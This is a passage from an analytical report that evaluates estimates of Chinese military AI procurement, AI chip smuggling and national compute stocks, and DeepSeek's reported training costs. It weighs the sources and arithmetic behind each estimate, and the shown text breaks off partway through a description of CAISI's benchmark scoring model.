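The contracts went to 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, though many had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state. Only 22 of the 273 (8 per cent) appeared on US export control and sanctions lists. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence* wrongly reported that only 22 were *not* subject to restrictions, which would mean that the lists covered 92 per cent of the suppliers.

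### How much the military spends on AI

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. They began with China's official defence budget for 2021, $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, 41 per cent of the budget had gone to equipment, so they put equipment spending at about $86 billion. They then assumed that AI made up the same share of equipment spending as it did of public contracts, 1.9 per cent.

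Of the 343 contracts, 205 listed a price, averaging $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. If the others cost the same on average, all 343 were worth $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. The remaining $1.5 billion or so of the estimate comes from assuming that AI made up the same share of the equipment spending outsiders can't see as of the spending they can.

This assumption is weak because 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts, not of their value. Suppose a navy signs 98 contracts for ships and missiles at $10 million each, and two AI contracts at $240,000 each. AI would account for 2 per cent of the contracts but only 0.05 per cent of the money. Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI spending goes to research rather than finished products. Those are good reasons to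 think the visible contracts understate the total, but true spending on AI equipment could still be below $1.6 billion if AI purchases are much smaller than the average equipment purchase.

For an upper limit, they used the 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) that Acharya and Arnold had calculated as the most China could have spent on defence AI research in 2018. The lower figure covers equipment and the upper one covers research, so they don't form a single range. If both were correct, the total would be $4.3 billion.

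Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was in the low billions of dollars and probably on par with American spending. They cited estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Since more than a third of the Chinese contracts were for unmanned or autonomous vehicles, the American figure should include both categories, for a total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. These estimates are consistent with either rough equality or a large American lead. "Low billions" is a reasonable guess for China's spending in 2020, but the contracts offer little support for anything more exact.

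### What the notices leave out

Secret purchases are the most obvious omission. About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret, so the researchers had little information about them. Buyers classified 52 per cent of their statements of requirements, 30 per cent of invitations to bid and only 12 per cent of awards. Public notices therefore show more about what the military has bought than about what it still needs. Some awards must be missing too, since the largest AI contract with a published price was worth just $3 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues think major weapons programmes are either classified or absent from the data.

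Work inside the state arms groups is also hard to see. In 2020 CASC bought a collision-avoidance system from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the purchase left a public record. But if CASC asks one of its own institutes to build a drone, it may not need to hold a tender. Contract data can therefore make outside suppliers look more important than they are.

The sample contains 2,845 notices in which buyers modified or cancelled earlier ones. An analyst who counts awards without checking these notices will include some purchases that never happened.

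Some notices disappear after publication. On 11 November 2026 Reuters reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research, had bought two Nvidia H200 chips, and cited a record on the university's website. By the next day the record was no longer accessible, according to AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. A September notice for two more H200s, which AFP had also seen, was inaccessible too. The timing suggests that the university removed them because of the publicity, though a technical fault is possible.

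Withdrawals like these make trends hard to interpret. Fewer AI notices could mean that the military is buying less or that it is more careful about what it publishes. Researchers can still keep copies, and enough notices stay online for large studies to continue.

### Newer studies

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) used 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 sample. The PLA may have bought more AI, but the two studies collected their notices separately, so better coverage could also explain part of the increase.

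State organisations look more important in the newer study. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector, led by the electronics group CETC, CASC and the weapons maker NORINCO. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most suppliers were private, because a few state groups can win many contracts each while many private firms win one or two. Only 338 of the 1,560 winners in the 2025 study won more than once. CSET concludes that the established arms companies lead, but that newer suppliers and research institutions from outside the traditional defence industry also matter.

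Universities can also be substantial suppliers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI systems in 2023 and 2024, according to Chin's Wall Street Journal article *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons. Others involved tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

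*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the PLA's demand for AI through thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the requests ranged from drone swarms and deepfake tools to systems that make decisions autonomously, and that the PLA was running many quick, cheap experiments. The requests show how widely the PLA is looking for uses of AI, but not which of these systems its units now have.

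Both sets of notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released the R1 model that made it famous. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, covers the following months in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. It found notices from military buyers that mention DeepSeek, papers by military institutions on how to use its models, and some trials already under way. The foundation acknowledges that notices for military AI are few on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds a day. Even so, the notices that mention DeepSeek are good evidence that parts of the PLA want to use its models.

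### Demand for American chips

On 18 November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report, which claims that China is trying to evade American export controls to get the best chips for "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. The commission found that AI chips from China's Huawei and Cambricon still trail those from the American firms Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, adds that the commission considers the resulting gap in compute substantial and attributes it largely to the export controls. The commission also found that Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as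 Malaysia.

Neither article gives the evidence for the claim about the military. An account of the report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk refers to procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked units sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips. The intended uses included cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Newtalk does not say whether the commission or someone else collected these records.

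Northwestern Polytechnical University is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so exports to it need a licence, which the department normally refuses. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that the university bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $131,000) and rented time on H200s and other powerful Nvidia chips under five further contracts. In 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, Reuters found other universities and research institutions doing the same, several of them with close links to military research.

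These records are strong evidence of demand but much weaker evidence that the chips are for weapons, since the university bought one pair for its management school and the other for its cybersecurity school. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the October record does not confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from. Four chips are also too few to train a large model, so the rental contracts may matter more.

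Purchase records also cannot establish the commission's claim that export controls cause most of the compute gap. A unit that asks for an Nvidia H200 may be unable to do its work on a Huawei chip, or it may have software written for Nvidia chips. To support that claim, the commission would need evidence on how many chips China can make and how many it would buy without the controls.

### Is every supplier part of the military effort?

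Winning a contract shows that a company has sold something to a military buyer. Whether the company is more deeply involved in the military effort depends on what it sold, how often and to whom. The public awards in the 2021 study included toilet seats and ball bearings as well as combat drones, and one of the AI contracts was for a $1,300 alarm. CSET states in the study that a company's appearance in it does not imply any violation of law.

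The winner may also be only a reseller. The contract for the opinion-grouping system went to an electronics wholesaler in Zhengzhou, and the related products it advertised came from another firm, Ruijie Networks. An analyst who lists only the winner can miss the manufacturer, but listing every manufacturer would be worse, because a company isn't part of China's military effort just because a PLA supplier sells or uses its products. For example, an online marketplace where PLA units buy drones advertises an underwater vehicle made by Kawasaki, a Japanese company, and another PLA contractor uses Nvidia processors in its translation products.

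DeepSeek's links to the PLA are harder to judge from procurement notices because the company releases open-weight models. A contractor can download one and build it into a military system without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A tender that names DeepSeek shows that the buyer wants its technology, but not that the company has dealt with the PLA. An award to DeepSeek, or a contract for its engineers to adapt a model, would be much better evidence of direct dealings.

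Shanghai Jiao Tong University won many military contracts, some of which required it to develop systems with an obvious use in combat. That record is hard to describe as ordinary product sales to the armed forces, but it doesn't mean that every laboratory at the university does military work.

Northwestern Polytechnical and the other universities in Reuters' records did not respond to its requests for comment. Nvidia did not respond either, but it has said elsewhere that export controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data centres. Their silence is not an admission, and a denial would settle little without the contract, which would show what the supplier had agreed to build.

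American officials who want to restrict these suppliers have to decide how much evidence to require. If a single sale is enough, they could blacklist more than a thousand organisations, including many that sold the PLA something trivial. If they require repeated work on weapons, they will miss suppliers whose most important contracts are secret. Sam Bresnick, who worked on the Georgetown studies, told the Wall Street Journal that the wide range of technologies involved shows the limits of America's ability to constrain Chinese military modernisation. In remarks that CSET also published, he warned that Washington was drifting towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

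## Corporate spending, chips and data centres

Large technology companies order Nvidia chips by the hundred thousand, while Chinese universities with military links buy them two or four at a time. These companies pay for most of the AI hardware in both the United States and China, so analysts often use their spending to compare the two countries' AI efforts. Analysts can also estimate how many chips each country has.

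### One report, two ratios

The China Finance 40 Forum team put China's spending at one-eighth of the American level when measured by major technology firms' capital expenditure, but at one-quarter when measured by total AI spending. Its November 2026 report put the Chinese total at $220 billion, with $160 billion for capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models, according to The Korea Times. The American total was $840 billion.

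The wider measure covers more companies as well as more kinds of spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend a combined $102 billion or so in 2026. If the Chinese team used a similar figure, nearly $60 billion of its $160 billion must come from other investors, such as telecoms operators and smaller data-centre companies.

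The team's national total for the United States, $840 billion, is only 10 per cent more than the $764 billion Goldman expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to spend. For China, the national total is more than double the company figure. American spending may be more concentrated in a few companies, but the team may also have counted the cost of training and running models only for China. The Korea Times does not break down the $840 billion. If all of it is capital expenditure, the comparable Chinese figure is $160 billion, or about one-fifth of the American level.

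Adding the cost of running models to capital expenditure can also count the same hardware twice. If a cloud company buys servers for $100 million and a start-up pays $30 million to train a model on them, the total is $130 million, but the start-up's rent helps the cloud company recover the cost of the servers. Researchers' pay and electricity can be added without double counting.

The team may have had a reason to prefer the narrower gap, because a month earlier People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called for more public confidence in China's progress in AI. But some of the team's findings were unflattering to China. It forecast that rising investment by major cloud companies would add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026, while AI investment by all Chinese companies would add less than 0.4 points to China's.

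Total spending is a reasonable measure of how much business AI generates in each country. Capital expenditure is a better measure of how much computing power each country is adding, provided it includes spending by everyone who builds data centres.

### What company reports reveal

Estimates of the American lead among the biggest companies agree fairly well. The Chinese team puts it at about 8:1, Goldman at 7.5:1 and Moody's at roughly 6:1. The estimates differ partly because they cover different companies. In April 2026 Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Goldman's figure is $114 billion higher, partly because it includes Oracle.

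Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025.

ByteDance is one of the largest Chinese spenders, but it is unlisted and doesn't publish the accounts that listed companies must. Outsiders therefore can't check the sum for ByteDance in Goldman's Chinese total against a filing. ByteDance's suppliers sometimes reveal more. DayOne, which runs data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes this company to be ByteDance.

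When a company rents chips, the capital expenditure appears in the owner's accounts. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited a report that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. If Aolani buys the hardware, a count of capital expenditure by Chinese technology companies will not include it, even though ByteDance gets the computing power.

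### What the money buys

A dollar usually buys less compute in China than in the United States, because export controls keep the best American chips out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compared Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950DT from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and costs roughly $40,000. Huawei's chip can perform 2 quadrillion, and Epoch assumes it costs about $20,000 because there is no authoritative price. At these prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as many operations per second for each dollar.

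Chinese companies that buy smuggled chips pay a premium, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at up to twice the manufacturer's price. In July 2026 Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in recent months. The table shows what $1 billion would buy at Epoch's prices, and what it would buy if the American chip's price doubled.

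| Chip and price | Number of chips | Arithmetic (quintillion 4-bit operations a second) | Memory bandwidth (petabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | 25,000 | 338 | 200 |
| Nvidia B300 at $80,000 | 12,500 | 169 | 100 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT at $20,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 200 |

Even at double the price, the American B300 does more computation per dollar than Huawei's chip, which helps explain why people smuggle it. Huawei's chip matches the B300 at its normal price on memory bandwidth per dollar, and beats it at the black-market price. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Generating a model's answers depends heavily on it, so China's disadvantage may be smaller for that work than for training.

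These comparisons assume that both chips run at full speed. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably fall further short of their rated performance. Chinese developers seem to agree. By 2025 they had built 22 notable models entirely in China but trained only two of them on Chinese chips, according to researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited by Expansión. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

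Weak chips also make companies spend more on power and construction. A company that needs seven chips to do the work of one has to connect, house and cool all seven. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by joining hundreds of them into one system, but Chan notes that these systems use power less efficiently than American ones. Cheap electricity in western China offsets some of the extra cost. Idle capacity raises costs further, because a data centre running at a quarter of its capacity spreads the cost of its buildings and chips over a quarter of the work it could do.

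These differences can make the compute gap much larger than the spending gap. If China spent a quarter as much as the United States on chips and got 3.4 times less compute per dollar, it would gain about one-fourteenth as much compute.

### Counting the chips

Analysts usually count hardware in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, and Nvidia's B200 as about two and a half.

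Counting chips in H100-equivalents undervalues some that are better at running models than at training them. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch puts their cost at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 for each H100-equivalent. That is a high price for the arithmetic speed, but Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving users.

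Official Chinese figures may use a different unit. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. An analyst who mistook these for 8-bit operations would get about 150,000 H100-equivalents. AI chips perform far fewer 32-bit operations per second than 8-bit ones, so hardware that met the target would be equivalent to far more than 150,000 H100s.

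Analysts tracking American chips can start with sales. Gregory Allen, an American policy researcher, testified to Congress that Nvidia had disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023. Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies sold by combining earnings reports with other company disclosures and analysts' coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It also checks whether its estimates would require more memory and packaging than the industry can supply (*AI chip components documentation*).

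Huawei's output is harder to establish, so Epoch estimates it from the supply of parts. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

| Memory in the chips | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that China can make in quantity | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
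| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Together these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei, it would be 6 per cent.

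Estimates that start from other parts of the supply chain can be much higher. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and it needs suitable memory to become a usable AI chip. SMIC's capacity is therefore an upper limit, and Epoch's estimate based on memory is probably closer to what Huawei can deliver.

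US officials thought Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee, while Epoch believes it made 800,000. Foreign parts may explain much of the difference. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 3 million dies that reached Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, enough to match the compute of a million H100s, according to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. An analyst who treats every Huawei chip as purely Chinese will overstate how much China can make by itself.

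Customs records show where hardware goes after it leaves the factory, but they can't be used to count AI chips directly. World Trade Atlas warns that the product codes don't distinguish AI processors from ordinary chips and computers. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can still reveal discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. However, the mismatch isn't proof of smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment began.

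### Watching a data centre from above

Satellite images can help show whether a data centre is finished and running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to follow the construction of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch first looked for buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI work, which ruled out one of the site's three zones. It then looked for signs that the equipment was in use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured streaks on the fans. The streaks appear when a fan is spinning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

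The researchers estimated the computers' maximum power use from the cooling equipment. They then converted that into compute using the efficiency of the chips they believed were inside.

| Date | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 | 3.3 |
| August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 | 6.4 |

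The site therefore cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. It has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch ranks as the world's largest AI data centre.

The conversion from power to compute is the weakest step, because photographs of a building's roof don't show which chips are inside. Epoch assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. The site has more compute than Epoch estimates if some of the chips are newer and more efficient, and less if many racks are empty. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a similar conversion for the American developer OpenAI. Epoch has better information in that case, because OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia chips and Epoch can estimate which models Nvidia sold each year.

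### Restricted chips in China

Smuggled chips appear in a manufacturer's accounts as sales to someone else, usually in another country, so analysts have to estimate them separately. The House Select Committee's April 2026 report lists criminal cases and press reports about chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. The table gives the main ones, with later information on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

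| Case | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation Gatekeeper", December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported, or the subject of attempted exports | One guilty plea, two other people charged |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers allegedly sent to an intermediary | Three people indicted |
| Attempted server order, March 2026 | $170 million | Three people charged |
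| Megaspeed | At least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reportedly bought, amount diverted unknown | Criminal investigation |
| DeepSeek | "Several thousand" restricted chips | Press report, supported by an unnamed US official |

The guilty plea is the strongest evidence, but the $160 million includes attempted exports, so it is not the value of the chips that arrived. According to a plea deal, investigators believe that 1,776 H100s in Epoch's list of cases reached China.

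The Super Micro case is far larger, but no court had ruled on it when the committee reported. The committee says the whole $2.5 billion was diverted to China. Epoch read the indictment more carefully and found that prosecutors explicitly alleged diversion for only $510 million of servers, although they also alleged that most of the intermediary's purchases went to China. Epoch therefore estimates that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

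The evidence about Megaspeed is mainly a discrepancy between the number of chips it imported and the number found at its sites. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch cites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or in transit. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that his company had broken no trade laws.

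Very little of this appears in trade and procurement records. C4ADS, a non-profit funded mostly by the US government, traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through other Asian countries between 2022 and 2025. It counted only chips that were explicitly named in the records, so its totals are minimums.

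Epoch tried to estimate the total volume of chip smuggling in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure to account for claims that might be false, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch's median assumption is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, the true number could be anywhere from 125,000 to a million. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

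Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch acknowledges that this averaging narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods used independent evidence, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

Earlier estimates don't provide much independent support either. CNAS estimated, partly from online listings for banned chips, that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk started from this figure when it estimated smuggling in 2025, and Epoch borrowed much of its reseller model from CNAS. The three estimates are close, but a mistake by CNAS could affect all of them.

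Large-scale smuggling is nevertheless very likely. Evidence from prosecutors, journalists and customs data supports this, and the total could fall below Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 only if many of the known allegations were wrong. The high estimate depends much more on guesses about undetected smuggling.

Some news reports exaggerate even these figures. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch estimated about two million advanced chips entered China through concealed shipments in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's published median is 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is under 1.1 million. Plans can also mislead. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in western China, but that figure doesn't show how many they had.

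### How much compute each country has

The earliest broad count of AI hardware by country was *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a census of more than 500 large systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the census and China 15 per cent. But the census covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclosed little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on such systems but treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned systems.

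Epoch's newer estimate uses customs records to track chips and adds Chinese production. Epoch found that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, though smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling gives a total of 1.5 million to 2.8 million, or about 7 to 13 per cent of the world's stock.

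Zakaria included compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. His April 2026 estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The world had about 20 million at the time.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | Known large systems | 75% | 15% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Compute that China owns or rents | | 14% (9–24%) |
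| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Location of compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

The two estimates from 2026 are closer than they look. ChinaTalk estimated that China rented more than a third of its compute abroad, which leaves at most about 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside the country, or 9 per cent of the world total. The agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because Zakaria took many of his chip counts from Epoch.

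His colleague Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services need, and ChinaTalk reports that he also arrived at 2.8 million. Corvino calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of the installed chips are working at any moment. He considered 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. His result is therefore consistent with Zakaria's estimate, but it doesn't rule out a total twice as high.

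80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's lead over China in AI computing power at 16:1, but Heffernan attributes that ratio to an analysis of *training* compute by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Epoch's shares give a lead of about 7:1 for all AI compute located in each country. The lead in training compute could still be much larger, because many Chinese chips are poorly suited to training.

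Ranking by ownership gives a different order again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers rent the chips they use. If an American company rents a server in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, the server counts as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

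Chinese companies rely on rented chips especially for advanced work. By November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of what developers could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It calls these figures illustrative. Such renting was generally legal before the Commerce Department issued a rule that month. According to a congressional disclosure, ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to send 1.12 million Nvidia H200s to their own data centres in Southeast Asia. The department returned the applications without acting on them.

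Legal exports could change China's share quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of compute in China, at least by rated speed, after American controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's sales. US regulators have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If these were all H200s and all arrived, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's total production for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. But the approved chips may not all be delivered, and Beijing has restricted purchases of American chips to protect Huawei and its other chipmakers.

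## Released models as evidence of hidden spending

Analysts can also estimate spending from the AI models that Chinese laboratories publish. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Some developers also report how many chips they used and for how long, which is enough to estimate the cost of the final training run. Estimating the developer's total spending is much harder, and the dispute over DeepSeek's V3 model is largely about the difference between that total and the cost of the final run.

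### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and gave its training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumed that each H800 would rent for $2 an hour. In the table, tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
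|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, to make the model follow instructions and reason better | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours come from DeepSeek's own record of the run, but the hourly price is an assumption. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

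DeepSeek said that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Because the total covers only chip rental, it also leaves out salaries and the computing needed to serve users. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress puts the number of earlier experiments in the hundreds. It also lists post-training among the omissions, but DeepSeek's total includes about $10,000 for post-training.

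Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which a competent team could achieve. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses somewhat different formulas and predicts 2.5 million hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* also calls it implausible that DeepSeek misreported its training cost.

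These checks show only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other. The company supplied both the token count and the hours, and nobody can determine the amount of training text from the finished model. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text and twice as many hours, then halved both figures in its report, the numbers would still be consistent.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

A month after the release, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published a far higher figure in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million in operating costs. *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the fleet at 50,000 Nvidia chips.

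*From SemiAnalysis, January 31* (2025), a repost of the analysts' text, explains part of the basis for the estimate. The analysts believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. The remaining 30,000 chips are therefore presumably H20s, some of which may not have arrived. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and the two used them for trading, serving users, research and training. The estimate could be well off because it comes from SemiAnalysis's model of chip supply, not from DeepSeek's accounts.

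Even if the $1.6 billion figure for 50,000 chips is right, it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million. It works out to $32,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $66 million to buy. DeepSeek's figure covers renting those chips for about two months, while the $1.6 billion is the price of owning a fleet about 24 times as large.

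*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which collects published training costs, lists $0.53 million for one stage of training MiniMax's M1 model. In that stage, 512 H800s ran for three weeks while the model practised tasks and learned from its scores. According to its audited accounts, MiniMax spent $189 million on research in 2024, the year before it released M1, or more than 350 times as much. The $0.53 million excludes M1's earlier training on 7.5 trillion tokens, but including that training would be unlikely to close much of the gap.

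A published training cost, if reported honestly, is a reasonable lower limit on what a developer spent, but it gives no upper limit.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Some analysts infer spending from what released models can do. They reason that if Chinese models are only months behind American ones, China must be spending more than its budgets and company accounts suggest. Judging this argument requires a measure of how far behind Chinese models are.

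The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has tested several DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Other tests covered censorship and resistance to hijacking, which have little to do with investment.

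NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is more useful for measuring the gap. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then treated the models like pupils sitting the same exam. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the chance of success is

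pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

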